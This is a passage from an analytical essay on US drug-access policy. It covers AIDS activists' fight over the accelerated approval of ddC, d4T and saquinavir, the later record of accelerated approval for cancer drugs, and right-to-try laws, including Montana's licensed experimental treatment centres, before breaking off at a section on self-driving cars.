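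Harrington saw the promise fail with ddC, the first drug that the FDA officially released this way. Its maker, Hoffmann-La Roche, had refused for two years to supply it through a parallel track, and thousands of patients were taking an underground version. The FDA tested samples and found that some pills contained no ddC and others ten times the recommended dose, enough to cause permanent nerve damage. Roche agreed to a parallel track only just before the drug's approval hearing in April 1992. In the one solid trial, twice as many patients had died in the first year on ddC alone as on AZT.

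Harrington, the patients' representative on the advisory committee, had seen no evidence that ddC in combination with AZT was safe or effective. After a long debate with other activists, he voted to approve it because most of the people he represented wanted him to. Roche promised follow-up studies but never carried them out. Results from a publicly funded trial, reported in 1993, showed that, overall, patients who had already taken AZT did no better on the two drugs together than on either one alone.

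A third drug, d4T, had a well-run access programme, but this could not make up for a small trial. Its maker, Bristol-Myers Squibb, gave it to 27,000 people by Harrington's count and randomly assigned them to one of two doses, which established that the lower dose was safer. But when Gonsalves sat on the advisory committee in May 1994, he judged that the company's confirmatory trial was too small to show whether d4T was better than AZT, and he would not vote for approval. The committee's chair, puzzled by the data, asked the FDA's head of antiviral drugs whether evidence was required, and he said no. She then asked whether it was allowed, and he said yes. The FDA approved d4T the same week that another activist group wrote to object, and Gonsalves proved right about the trial.

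### The saquinavir letter

By then companies were testing a new class of drug, the protease inhibitors, which attack a different part of the virus. Roche had the first one in trials, saquinavir. Researchers had tried it, with AZT and ddC, on 302 patients who had already taken AZT for at least four months. The main results after 24 weeks were these:

| | AZT, ddC and saquinavir | AZT and saquinavir | AZT and ddC |
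|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 95 | 98 | 100 |
| CD4 count rose by 25 cells or by 25% | 63% | 53% | 33% |
| HIV grown from blood cells fell tenfold | 44% | 9% | 22% |
| Major clinical events | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Deaths | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The three drugs together did best on both blood measurements. The investigators said that too few patients had died or fallen ill to show whether the treatment prolonged life, and that in some patients the gain in CD4 cells had begun to fade after week 12. Saquinavir with AZT raised CD4 counts more than ddC with AZT did, but suppressed the virus in fewer patients, so it was unclear whether saquinavir was stronger than ddC.

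Harrington also suspected that the dose was too low. Only about 4 per cent of the drug reached the bloodstream, and Roche had never found the highest dose that patients could tolerate. When he raised this in 1992 on the committee that planned the trial, two senior scientists went into the hallway with Roche's representative, looked at some papers, and came back to say that the dose was fine. The statistical reviewer had warned that the trial could not detect a moderate effect.

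In the summer of 1994 Roche prepared to ask for accelerated approval on these results, when only 99 people had taken the triple combination. Eight activists objected in a letter to Kessler on 16 June. They came from the Treatment Action Group (TAG), a small New York group that included Harrington and Gonsalves, and from three other AIDS organisations. The letter, republished by TAG (1994), urged him not to invite Roche's application until the FDA, its advisers, the company and people with AIDS had discussed what evidence the new class of drugs should need.

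The activists argued that too few people had taken saquinavir for long enough to reveal its dangers, and that nobody had checked whether blood measurements predicted survival with a protease inhibitor. They also feared that once the FDA approved saquinavir, researchers would feel obliged to compare later protease inhibitors with it, and matching an unproven drug would not prove that a new one worked. Patients would then face a "deadly double bind", in which refusing the drug might shorten their lives and taking it might poison them for no benefit. The signatories did not trust Roche to resolve this after approval because it had broken its promises on ddC.

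The Treatment Action Group (TAG) proposed a large, simple trial in place of the usual access programme. Anyone with HIV and a CD4 count below 500 could join, and participants would be randomly assigned to one of two doses of saquinavir or to a placebo. They could also take any older drugs they chose. People with fewer than 50 CD4 cells, or for whom every standard drug had failed, would get saquinavir through a separate programme. A TAG co-founder said in POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, that the group first estimated the trial's size at 18,000 patients.

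That number looks extravagant beside Roche's trials, but the arithmetic supports it. Roche designed one of them on the assumption that 25 per cent of patients on ddC alone would fall seriously ill or die within a year, and that a better treatment would cut this to 12 per cent. The usual formula for a trial with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference requires about this many patients in each group:

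n = 10.5 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients who fall ill or die in the two groups. If these are 25 and 12 per cent, n is about 180. But the best result anyone had seen in such patients, from ddI, was a relative improvement of only about 15 per cent. A drug that good would reduce 25 per cent to a little over 21 per cent, which raises n to about 2,650. The smaller trial would probably miss such a benefit, and doctors would go on guessing. TAG's total is not far-fetched, since there are three groups, and patients at early and late stages of infection have to be analysed separately.

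The proposal seemed to contradict what ACT UP had said about placebos in 1989. The POZ essay argues that the objection no longer held, because patients on placebo in the earlier trials had to go without other HIV drugs, whereas under the proposal every patient would keep the best treatment available. Spencer Cox of TAG, one of the signatories, conceded more. Time quoted him as saying of the group's earlier campaign for speed, "We were naive," and adding, "There are standards for a reason."

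### The reaction and the four conditions

Roche faxed the letter to scores of activist organisations, and many of them were furious. Harrington writes that TAG became the most unpopular AIDS organisation in the country. Critics accused it of trying to destroy accelerated approval, and in August the financial magazine Barron's ran Cox's picture under a headline about whether there were too many drugs for AIDS. At an FDA hearing in September, activists denounced TAG for two days.

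The two sides disagreed partly about whom they represented. Harrington described many of the activists who came to company meetings as "intoxicated with access", people with good doctors and the latest information who wanted each new pill as soon as possible. He thought that most people with HIV had neither, and that many did not want an expensive, toxic drug without clear evidence of benefit. In the POZ essay, a gay white man with a specialist doctor wrote that patients in the public clinics of New York, Newark and Miami rarely got anything but AZT. He thought that most doctors would not bother with the newer drugs until a trial had shown that they worked, and that early approval therefore reached only patients who knew to ask.

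TAG's opponents also had a serious point. Someone with 40 CD4 cells might not live to see the result of a trial that, according to Time, would last two to five years, and TAG's separate programme for such patients was only a proposal. TAG had also written to Kessler without consulting widely. Harrington later called that a mistake, because with more consultation other activists might have understood that the group did not want to stop accelerated approval or deny anyone access.

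For the September hearing TAG spelled out what it would accept. Harrington (1995) lists four conditions for accelerated approval of a protease inhibitor:

1. Controlled trials that measure illness and death are well under way and likely to show whether the drug works.
2. Controlled studies show favourable changes in CD4 counts and in the amount of virus.
3. Researchers know enough about the drug's safety, and the risks are acceptable.
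4. The company has run an expanded access programme.

These calmed the argument by making clear that TAG still supported early approval. In November 1994 activists issued a consensus statement calling for a saquinavir parallel track, and TAG worked with other groups to press all three companies with protease inhibitors to supply them to people with advanced AIDS. Roche agreed to provide 4,000 places, starting in the third quarter of 1995. It opened the programme so late that only about 1,500 people had joined by October, too recently for the FDA to learn much about safety before its decision. Roche awarded places by lottery but did not follow the people who lost. This disappointed Harrington, because comparing the survival of winners and losers would have provided a randomised trial with little extra work.

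### What happened to saquinavir

Roche roughly doubled one of its main trials, to more than 3,000 patients. In November 1995 Harrington told the FDA's advisers that the company had substantially met TAG's conditions, and TAG supported accelerated approval, with a prominent warning that the drug might make HIV resistant to other drugs in its class. The FDA approved saquinavir in December, and pharmacies were selling it the next day for about $6,000 a year.

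Saquinavir soon had better competitors. Abbott had tested its protease inhibitor, ritonavir, in a trial of the kind TAG wanted, adding either ritonavir or a placebo to whichever older drugs patients chose. In February 1996 the company announced that ritonavir had halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS. The FDA approved it almost at once, and within weeks gave accelerated approval to Merck's indinavir. In many people who took the new drugs, the amount of virus in the blood fell by 99 per cent or more. In May, Roche reported that saquinavir, taken with an older drug, also prolonged life in advanced patients, so the FDA had been right to think it worked.

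But Roche was selling too low a dose. In June 1997 Harrington wrote that a new formulation was safe and produced blood levels eight times higher. He added that twice the licensed dose had already looked stronger and equally tolerable when the FDA made its decision. That year the government's treatment guidelines did not list the original capsule among the preferred first treatments.

Taking a weak dose could also make a stronger drug less effective later, because it lets HIV survive and evolve resistance. Researchers studied 72 people who had taken saquinavir for an average of more than two years and switched some of them to indinavir. After eight weeks, the viral load of those who switched had fallen by about 74 per cent, much less than in other trials of protease inhibitors. The study was small, and the patients had to keep taking their old companion drugs for those eight weeks, which may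 partly explain the poor result.

Harrington concluded in 2001 that thousands more people would have lost the benefit of the better drugs if the FDA had approved saquinavir in mid-1994, and that TAG's letter had helped to prevent this. The first claim is plausible, but the second is doubtful, because the TAG co-founder who wrote in POZ says the FDA told the group that it had already warned Roche it was too early. TAG more likely influenced the trials. Abbott used the control group that TAG had asked for, and its result gave doctors the clearest evidence on an HIV drug since the first AZT trial ten years earlier.

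### Would a slower FDA have cost 86,000 lives?

By contrast, James Driscoll, an activist who worked with Republican politicians to speed up the FDA, writes in the Washington Examiner's *The lesson of the coronavirus* that the agency tried to delay the protease inhibitor combinations for three years to test them more thoroughly. He says that activists prevented the delay, which would have led to at least 86,000 American deaths.

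US death certificates record about 43,000 deaths from HIV in 1995, 31,000 in 1996, 16,500 in 1997 and 13,400 in 1998. If deaths had stayed at the 1995 level through 1998, about 68,000 more people would have died. Driscoll's number is therefore roughly right for three years without any of the new drugs, although "at least" is too strong. Even 68,000 is right only if the protease inhibitors caused the whole fall, and trials had also shown that some combinations of the older drugs were better than AZT alone.

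Evidence for the three-year delay is much harder to find. *Cocktail Hour*, a magazine article from the period reprinted by the Stacks Reader, reports that in 1996 three protease inhibitors became the fastest-approved drugs in the FDA's history. Harrington, who often criticised the agency for laxity, says that it was asking companies to apply earlier than ever. The publisher's summary of Driscoll's book, *How AIDS Activists Challenged America and Saved the FDA from Itself*, is more cautious than his article, and says that the FDA's wish for lengthy trials would "possibly delay" the drugs. According to Kirkus Reviews, which found the book gripping but rancorous, Driscoll also accuses left-wing activists in New York of resisting faster approval. The best-documented proposal for a trial lasting several years came from these activists' group, TAG.

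A more realistic comparison is with an FDA that had refused to rely on surrogate endpoints. Ritonavir would have reached patients at about the same time, because Abbott could show that it saved lives. Indinavir would have had to wait for a trial showing the same. That trial had reported by June 1997, so the delay would have been about fifteen months at most. More people would have died, since not everyone could tolerate ritonavir, but far fewer than in three years without any protease inhibitor. Faster approval would not always have helped, because Merck did not have enough indinavir to sell in February 1996.

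TAG's own plan might have done more harm, because a placebo trial of 18,000 people would have left thousands of them without a protease inhibitor for as long as it ran. But if a drug halves the death rate, a trial that counts deaths can show this quickly, as Abbott's did in six months, and the researchers can then stop the trial and offer the drug to everyone. A trial has to run for years only when the benefit is modest, and then the people who wait lose less. Delay is most dangerous for patients too ill to wait even six months, and TAG's plan would have given them the drug outside the trial.

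### The record since 1992

Most accelerated approvals now go to cancer drugs. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, identified 129 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved this way between 2013 and 2023. Of the 46 approved more than five years earlier, 20 (43 per cent) had been shown in confirmatory trials to lengthen survival or improve quality of life. The FDA had nonetheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, at least nine of them without such evidence. It had withdrawn ten, and the other seven were still awaiting a result after a median of 6.3 years.

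The gap arises because the FDA often accepts another surrogate as confirmation. Of the 48 uses it converted to regular approval, 19 had evidence of longer survival, 21 relied on progression-free survival (the time before a cancer grows or the patient dies), and seven relied on how many tumours shrank, in most cases with how long they stayed smaller. One was converted despite a negative trial. Cliff said in *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), a report from the cancer research association AACR, that the FDA "relinquishes significant leverage" when it converts an approval, because it can no longer press the company as hard for further trials.

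A drug that lacks proof of longer survival may still help. Patients with slow-growing cancers often go on to other treatments, which can hide a real effect on survival, so Cliff recommends collecting good data on quality of life for those diseases. The 43 per cent would also rise if some of the unfinished trials succeeded. But it is low for drugs that patients have been able to buy for five years or more, and a later study of a different set of approvals had similar results. Naci and colleagues found that fewer than half of the Medicare patients they counted had received a drug for a use in which it lengthened life. They also calculated that early access cost Medicare about $26,000 for each year of life gained in melanoma and $4.5 million in breast cancer.

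Friends of Cancer Research, which supports the programme, counts 344 accelerated approvals for all diseases in *30 Years of Accelerated Approval*. The FDA has converted 54 per cent of them to full approval and withdrawn 13 per cent, which the group takes as a sign of success. But the FDA can convert the approval of a drug that doesn't help patients live longer or better. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used results from ordinary practice and found better outcomes for most of the drugs studied than for existing treatments. Three of the four researchers work for Genentech, which sells cancer drugs. Their comparison was not randomised, so, as with registries, patients who get a new drug may differ from those who don't. Their argument is stronger for rare cancers, where a large randomised trial may be impossible.

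### Congress catches up with the activists

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power that TAG had wanted it to use in 1994. AgencyIQ's *FDA’s new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process* reports that the agency can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, or to start within a set time afterwards. Companies must report their progress every 180 days, and the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw a failed drug. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* supports the rule on timing, finding that companies finished confirmatory trials of cancer drugs sooner when they had begun them before approval. But companies with a strong drug may be more willing to start early, so the rule may do less for weak drugs.

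In January 2025 the FDA published a draft saying that it "generally intends" to require confirmatory trials to be underway before it grants accelerated approval (Gibson Dunn, *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval*, 2025). By May 2026 the agency had not issued a final version of its new framework (Anbil, *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24*, 2026).

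Officials also have to be willing to use their powers. The confirmatory trial of Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease in boys, missed its main goal. In June 2024 the FDA gave the therapy regular approval anyway and extended it to more patients, against the advice of three of its review teams. It restricted the treatment in 2025, after two patients died of liver failure. Such overrides do not seem to be the norm. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, a report from the health department's inspector general, found cause for concern in 3 of 24 approvals. The FDA had granted all three despite doubts among its reviewers or outside advisers, and two of those drugs are now off the market.

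Some of the FDA's changes in 2026 make approval easier, and others may make it harder. According to RAPS's *Høeg touts FDA efforts to speed rare disease drugs to market* (2026), the agency will now accept a single well-designed trial for any product, as it previously did for rare diseases. In June it published a draft on what counts as proof that a drug works. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) notes that in the draft the FDA prefers direct measures of benefit "when feasible" and treats surrogates as an alternative, which could make accelerated approval harder to get. A useless drug would meet the usual statistical threshold by luck once in forty trials. Under the draft, the FDA would accept a weaker result in some circumstances, but it also warns that meeting the threshold may not be enough for a drug that seemed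 unlikely to work.

Tightening accelerated approval affects only part of the problem, since companies can often get regular approval based on a surrogate endpoint. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a JAMA study of two decades of approvals for adult cancer drugs. Most were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogate endpoints, and they did not require the confirmatory trial that accelerated approval does.

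The FDA is loosening its requirements for treatments of very rare diseases. In February 2026 it proposed a way to approve treatments designed for individual patients where a randomised trial is not feasible. Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, said in RAPS's *FDA proposes plausible mechanism pathway* that companies could win accelerated or regular approval "based on the experience of individuals". *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) reports that on 14 October the agency announced it would "reimagine" its regulation of rare-disease treatments. TAG's solution, an 18,000-person trial, is impossible for a disease with forty patients. The 1989 plan for the parallel track is more useful, since it asked doctors to report what happened to everyone who took the drug. With so few patients, losing track of even a handful could leave the next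 family with no evidence about whether to try it.

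## Right-to-try laws and what they changed

AIDS activists won earlier access to drugs by bargaining with the FDA, but the next large campaign tried to bypass the agency. A father whose daughter had died asked judges to declare that dying patients have a constitutional right to unapproved drugs. After he lost, a think tank asked legislators to create such a right. The father and the think tank both assumed that the FDA was the main thing keeping patients from the drugs. The federal right-to-try law has been in force for eight years, long enough to test that assumption.

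### The Abigail Alliance case

Abigail Burroughs, a student at the University of Virginia, died of head and neck cancer in June 2001, aged 21. Her oncologist thought Erbitux, an experimental drug, might help her. She did not qualify for a trial, and her family could not persuade the maker to supply the drug outside one. Her father, Frank, founded the Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs, which sued the FDA in 2003. The FDA approved Erbitux for head and neck cancer in 2006, so her doctor's guess was reasonable, though nobody can know whether the drug would have saved her.

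The US Constitution forbids the government to take a person's life or liberty without due process of law. The Alliance argued that this gives terminally ill adults with no approved treatment left a right to obtain drugs that have passed phase 1, the first and smallest stage of human testing. Courts recognise an unwritten right of this kind only if those claiming it describe it precisely and show that it is deeply rooted in the nation's history. To meet this test, the Alliance argued that for most of that history Americans took whatever medicine they could find, and that the government did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962. It also cited old common-law rules that excuse acts of necessity or self-defence and penalise anyone who prevents a rescue.

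In 2006, two judges on a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington accepted this. The full court reversed them in August 2007, by eight votes to two. Judge Thomas Griffith wrote for the majority that American governments had long regulated dangerous drugs, and that people did not have a right to be free of rules on effectiveness just because those rules came late. The court rejected the necessity argument because Congress had already weighed the risks and benefits of untested drugs, and a court could not use the necessity rule to overturn its judgement. It also rejected the self-defence argument, since nobody knows whether a drug that has only passed phase 1 will save or poison the patient. Without a fundamental right at stake, the government needed only a rational reason for its policy, and protecting patients from unsafe drugs was one.

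Judge Judith Rogers dissented. She thought the majority had described the right too narrowly, as a right to experimental drugs, when the Alliance was claiming a person's right to try to save her own life. The choice of description largely decided the case, because the right to try to save one's own life has a much longer history. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in January 2008. The majority had suggested that the Alliance take its arguments to elected politicians, and other campaigners soon did.

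A court win for the Alliance might not have helped someone in Abigail's position. It would have stopped the FDA from forbidding a sale, but the maker of Erbitux could still have refused to sell.

### The model bill and the 2018 Act

The right-to-try campaign began partly with Cancer Treatment Centers of America, a chain of for-profit hospitals. Its executives approached the Goldwater Institute in September 2012 because they found expanded access too cumbersome. A consultant to the chain coined the phrase "right to try", according to a news report quoted by Science-Based Medicine, a website that campaigns against unproven treatments.

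The institute wrote a model bill, and in 2014 Colorado became the first state to enact a version of it. The bill covers patients with an advanced disease and no known cure. A patient may ask the maker for an experimental drug that has finished phase 1 trials if a doctor recommends it and the patient consents in writing. The maker may refuse, and if it agrees, it may charge no more than the drug costs to make. Insurers don't have to pay for it, and a medical board may not discipline a doctor simply for recommending it.

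About forty states passed such laws, but a state cannot waive federal drug law, so a company still needed the FDA's permission to ship an unapproved drug to a patient. Some of the laws also let insurers refuse coverage to patients who took a drug this way. Lisa Kearns and Alison Bateman-House compared the first 32 laws and found that 16 allowed this for hospice care and four for all health insurance. NYU Langone's *Working Group on Compassionate Use & Preapproval Access Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide from a group that opposes right-to-try laws and includes Kearns and Bateman-House, traces several of these provisions to the model bill.

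President Trump signed the federal Right to Try Act on 30 May 2018. It lets a company supply an unapproved drug to a patient with a life-threatening disease without asking the FDA for permission.

### Two routes to an unapproved drug

A patient who cannot join a trial now has two ways to get an unapproved drug, and both require her doctor to ask the company first. The table shows who can refuse at each step.

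| Step | Expanded access | Federal right to try |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's condition | Serious or life-threatening, with no approved alternative and no suitable trial | Life-threatening, with approved options exhausted and no suitable trial |
| Drug | At any stage, even if only animals have taken it | Must have finished phase 1 and still be in active development |
| Doctor | Can refuse to request or give it | Can refuse to request or give it |
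| Company | Can refuse to supply it | Can refuse to supply it |
| FDA | Can refuse, or change the treatment plan | Has no say |
| Ethics board | Can refuse | Can refuse only if the hospital requires its review |
| Patient | Can decline, after reading a consent form that meets federal standards | Can decline, but the form need not meet those standards |

Right to try removes FDA review and ethics board review, which are both usually quick. The FDA answers emergency requests the same day and others in a median of four days. Since 2017, a single member of the ethics board has been able to approve treatment, and in an emergency the doctor can treat the patient first and tell the board within five days. NYU Langone's group thinks the company's decision on whether to provide the drug probably takes longest, and neither right to try nor the FDA's process shortens it.

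The FDA's review can also help the patient. In a study of 150 expanded-access proposals, the agency's comments led to changes in 11 per cent, such as a different dosing schedule or an extra safety precaution. FDA staff can see confidential results from other trials of the same drug, which the patient's doctor usually cannot.

Expanded access can be fast. KJ Muldoon, a baby in Philadelphia, was born with a rare genetic disorder that let ammonia build up in his blood, and doctors designed a gene-editing treatment for his particular mutation. The FDA cleared the expanded-access request within a week, and he received his first dose in February 2025. Unlike most patients, he had a hospital, several laboratories and manufacturers all working on his behalf, and he did not need a reluctant company to agree.

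### How many people have used the law

The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs supplied under the Act from its signing to the end of 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. That makes 21 drugs, or fewer if companies supplied the same drug in more than one year. Companies must also tell the agency how many patients they treated, but the public summary leaves those numbers out.

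Expanded access is much larger than right-to-try. In the 2021 fiscal year the FDA let 2,277 requests proceed, all but 29 of them for single patients. Those 29 may account for most of the people treated, since one programme before the pandemic supplied more than 35,000 people. The agency rejects only about 1% of single-patient requests.

President Trump said in April and May 2026 that the Act had saved thousands of lives. *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* reports that the White House provided no evidence when asked in June. The Goldwater Institute said it could not track use because of patient privacy laws. Bateman-House called the claim a "gross misestimate". Without a patient count, nobody can give the true figure, but even two thousand lives would mean that the 21 drugs had saved an average of about 95 people each, and most experimental drugs do not work.

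Supporters have a better case that the laws helped indirectly. The FDA received about 1,200 single-patient requests a year between 2010 and 2015, and about 3,600 between 2019 and 2023. Singer told the fact-checkers that the campaign made more people aware of expanded access and pushed the FDA to simplify its application, which now takes about 45 minutes. Bateman-House also thinks the publicity probably helped. However, some of the increase must be due to Covid. A Goldwater spokesperson dismissed the shorter form at the time as "lipstick on a pig", and the FDA had begun work on it before Congress passed the Act.

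### Why companies refuse

Few companies have supplied drugs under the Act, although doctors have asked for them. In a survey of 238 community oncologists, 46 per cent had tried expanded access and 14 per cent, or about 33 doctors, had tried to use right to try. Companies have several reasons to refuse, and the Act dealt with only some of them.

One reason is that a small company often makes only enough of a drug for its trial, so each dose it gives away may leave a trial participant without one. Even Merck, a large company, ran short of indinavir in 1996. The FDA doesn't control supply, so removing the agency from the process doesn't make more of the drug available.

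Fear of lawsuits explains less of companies' reluctance to provide unapproved drugs than it seems to. The Act protects companies from lawsuits in all cases, and doctors in most, yet companies have hardly used it. NYU Langone's group knows of no reported liability suit over expanded access, which offers no such protection. Lawyers may still advise caution, but companies that were mainly worried about lawsuits would have switched to right-to-try.

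Money matters more, because a company can charge no more than its direct costs under either expanded access or right-to-try, and most companies that use expanded access give the drug away. Nobody reimburses them for the staff who handle requests or the lawyers who check them. Small companies depend on investors between trials, and investors have little reason to fund treatment that brings in no revenue.

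Companies also worry that deaths outside their trials will count against their drugs. Patients who ask for unapproved drugs tend to be sicker than trial participants, and more of them will die whatever they take. The Act limits the FDA's freedom to count such deaths against a drug. The FDA's summary shows that the agency did not use results from any of the 21 drugs to judge an application, and no company asked it to. But news of a death could still put off investors.

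Large companies have a further reason to prefer the FDA's involvement. If patients do well under expanded access, the company can include the results in its application, and if they do badly, it can point out that the agency reviewed the treatment. Bateman-House says a company seeking FDA approval has little incentive to avoid the agency when giving patients the drug. Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson both say they want the FDA involved.

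The FDA therefore seldom refuses requests itself, but it influences the companies that do. Federal rules bar companies from charging more than cost, and a company that bypasses the agency will still need its approval later. Supporters of right to try can reasonably say that the 2018 Act removed a four-day step but left companies' reasons for refusing in place. The newer state laws try to change those reasons, mainly by letting companies make a profit.

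### Montana's licensed clinics

Montana's right-to-try law went furthest. The 2015 law was for terminally ill patients, but in 2023 legislators opened it to everyone, including people who are not seriously ill. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *50-12-104. Patient requirements* (2025), a patient must have considered the approved treatments, received a recommendation from their health care provider, given informed consent and obtained a document confirming all this.

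In 2025 the Montana legislature also created licensed experimental treatment centres. Under *SB 535* (2025), a licence costs $10,000 to apply for and $5,000 a year to renew, and companies may charge patients whatever they like for a drug that has passed phase 1. Each centre must spend 2 per cent of its net profits on access for Montana residents, either by treating some of them free or by paying into a fund for insurance premiums. The Electric's *Morals in medicine* (2025) reports that House members added that requirement in committee and removed a clause protecting the centres' providers from lawsuits. During the debate Representative Kathy Love, a Republican, objected that the bill's supporters in committee came from the biotech industry and were "not private citizens".

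The best-known backer is Niklas Anzinger, who runs an investment firm and a biotech community in Próspera, a special economic zone in Honduras. He helped draft the law with an industry group that promotes research on ageing. He told a reporter that he had no ties to Montana, which had "only existed in my imagination", according to MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026). He also assembled the only active review board, a private panel that must approve a treatment before a centre can offer it. Its members include the ageing researcher Matt Kaeberlein, a Montana oncologist and the philosopher Jessica Flanigan, whose book *Pharmaceutical Freedom* argues for letting people take unapproved drugs. The board's approval has no federal legal status, according to *Montana’s Right-to-Try Law Enters a New Phase*.

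Montana's rules took effect on 25 July 2026 and are in some respects stricter than critics had feared. The Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services' *Notice of Adoption* (2026) requires a review board to have at least five members, including a Montana doctor, an ethicist and a researcher who understands outcome data. Centres must report serious harm to the state within five days, and the board must publish a yearly summary of harms and results. Centres must also keep evidence that each patient "evaluated and attempted" approved treatments, although the statute requires patients only to evaluate them.

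Other protections are weaker. Board members may not have a financial interest in the centre whose treatments they review, but for other conflicts, such as shares in the drug's maker, the rules rely on professional standards of disclosure. Officials rejected a request to make centres tell patients in the consent form about the relevant phase 1 trial. They also declined to require the kind of ethics review that trials undergo, saying that the centres do not run trials.

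In August 2026 the board approved its first treatment, a combination of sound and an antihistamine meant to reverse hearing loss, according to Reason's *Montana is trying to break the FDA's monopoly on experimental treatments* (2026). Anzinger expects at least ten more submissions within a year. If he is right, Montana could attract more treatments in a year than the federal Act usually has, which would support the view that price was holding companies back. But hearing loss is not fatal, and campaigners had won public support for right to try by talking about dying patients.

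Federal law remains an obstacle. Tuccille (2025), in *Texans Gain the Right To Try Individualized Medical Treatments*, writes that the centres' drugs will have to be made in Montana to stay outside federal regulation, which is difficult for a company based anywhere else. The FDA could also halt a company's trials elsewhere. Supporters therefore want the agency to promise not to act against firms that follow state law. The FDA may be a real barrier here, because a company with a valuable drug has the most to lose from displeasing it. Geiger, in *The Montana Experiment*, describes Brody, a boy whose genetic condition causes seizures and developmental delays. A company had said it would consider supplying a drug that might help him, but he still did not have it a year after Montana's governor signed the law.

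### New Hampshire and treatments for one patient

New Hampshire has moved more cautiously. In 2025 it expanded its law for terminally ill patients, and in 2026 its House voted 181 to 151 for HB 1735, which would extend coverage to people with chronic and debilitating conditions. A Senate committee voted 3 to 2 on 6 May to send the bill for further study. *Act Now to Help Patients* (2026), an appeal from the Christian campaign group Cornerstone, called this "effectively killing it" and urged supporters to phone their senators. It mentioned people with deafness and blindness, and a company in Manchester, New Hampshire, that makes grafts from patients' own stem cells but sells them only in Florida. The committee's narrow vote suggests that legislators find it harder to waive the FDA's rules for patients who have years to live. Such patients can wait for a trial and have more to lose if a treatment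 harms them.

Other states have passed laws for treatments designed for a single patient, often from the patient's own genetic sequence. The original right-to-try laws do not cover these treatments, because a drug made for one person cannot first pass a phase 1 trial in other people. Arizona was among the first states to act, and Texas followed in 2025 with SB 984, based on another Goldwater model bill. About seventeen states now have such laws. They typically require the treatment to come from a facility that meets federal standards, which offers some protection against bad manufacturing but does not show that the treatment works.

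Congress is considering a similar bill. It would require review by an ethics board, which the 2018 Act does not, and would encourage doctors to collect results, according to *The Right to Try for Individualized Treatments Act* from Rep. Harshbarger's office.

The FDA's own proposal for such treatments, its draft guidance of February 2026, relies on what the agency calls a "plausible mechanism". A company would show that its treatment acts on the specific fault that causes the disease, and that patients did better than expected from the usual course of the disease. Once the FDA approved the treatment, insurers might pay for it and the company could legally earn money from it in every state. Harshbarger's office correctly objects that the FDA can withdraw guidance at any time. But a right to request a treatment does little for patients if no company can afford to make it, and the prospect of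 approval would give companies more reason to try.

### Will the clinics produce evidence?

Supporters say that state programmes will pay for research as well as treatment. An article in Pharmaceutical Executive gives the example of Sarah Nauser, a former police officer with ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. She could not join a trial because her breathing capacity was 42 per cent and the usual minimum is 65. Across 38 ALS trials, the entry rules would have excluded about 60 per cent of patients at diagnosis. The article argues that a company treating such people in Montana would learn about doses and side effects that its trials would miss. The company could drop a drug that failed early on, or use promising results to attract investors and volunteers for a proper trial. The article calls for the FDA to issue rules for accepting the results.

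Kaeberlein, who has criticised the "Wild West" of longevity clinics, makes a more modest case for Montana. He sees it as a middle ground with independent review and systematic records. Patients who would otherwise fly to an unregulated clinic abroad might be safer there, and doctors might learn from their cases.

Critics reply that the clinics will sell unproven drugs to people who cannot judge them. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist who has long studied early access, compared the programme to gambling. Science-Based Medicine stresses that phase 1 trials show little, since some enrol as few as ten people. If a drug seriously harms one patient in ten, a trial of ten people has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of including no such case. With thirty people, the chance is still about 4 per cent, and a harm that affects one patient in a hundred would probably not appear in either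 trial. Phase 1 also says little about whether a drug works. Even the supporters' article gives a company with a drug at this stage only a 10 per cent chance of final approval.

It will be hard to fill that gap with the clinics' records. Patients will choose the treatment themselves and pay for it, and hearing can seem better to someone who has spent a lot of money on improving it. Without a comparison group, doctors will find it hard to tell a modest benefit from a patient's hopes or the natural ups and downs of a disease. The records could still be useful as an early warning, because a very large effect would be easier to see, as would an injury that is common among treated patients but rare otherwise.

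Supporters are also optimistic in expecting companies to pay for trials with their Montana income. Gonsalves's objection to conditional approval applies even more strongly here, because Montana does not require a trial at all. Much depends on the price. MIT Technology Review spoke to one company that planned to sell its drugs at cost and another that preferred a market price. It reported that the median price of new drugs for rare diseases was recently $218,872. A company charging that much could earn over $10 million from fifty patients, which would help pay for a trial but could also make the company reluctant to start one.

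Montana could reduce the conflict by copying the better AIDS access programmes. It could license a treatment for a limited time, renew the licence only while a controlled trial was recruiting, and require centres to follow every patient, including those who stopped coming. A centre with more applicants than doses could award places by lottery and also follow the applicants who missed out, as Harrington wanted Roche to do with saquinavir.

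## Blind riders, wheelchair users and self-driving cars

A patient who flies to Montana for an unproven drug mainly risks her own health, but a driverless taxi also puts people who did not order it at risk, so a council or state agency has to decide for them. It has to consider what disabled people lose while they wait and whether the cars make the streets more dangerous. There is now a fairly good answer to the safety question for one company, Waymo. A committee in Washington, D.C., rejected driverless taxis anyway in November 2026, probably more because of jobs than crashes.

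### What blind riders ask for

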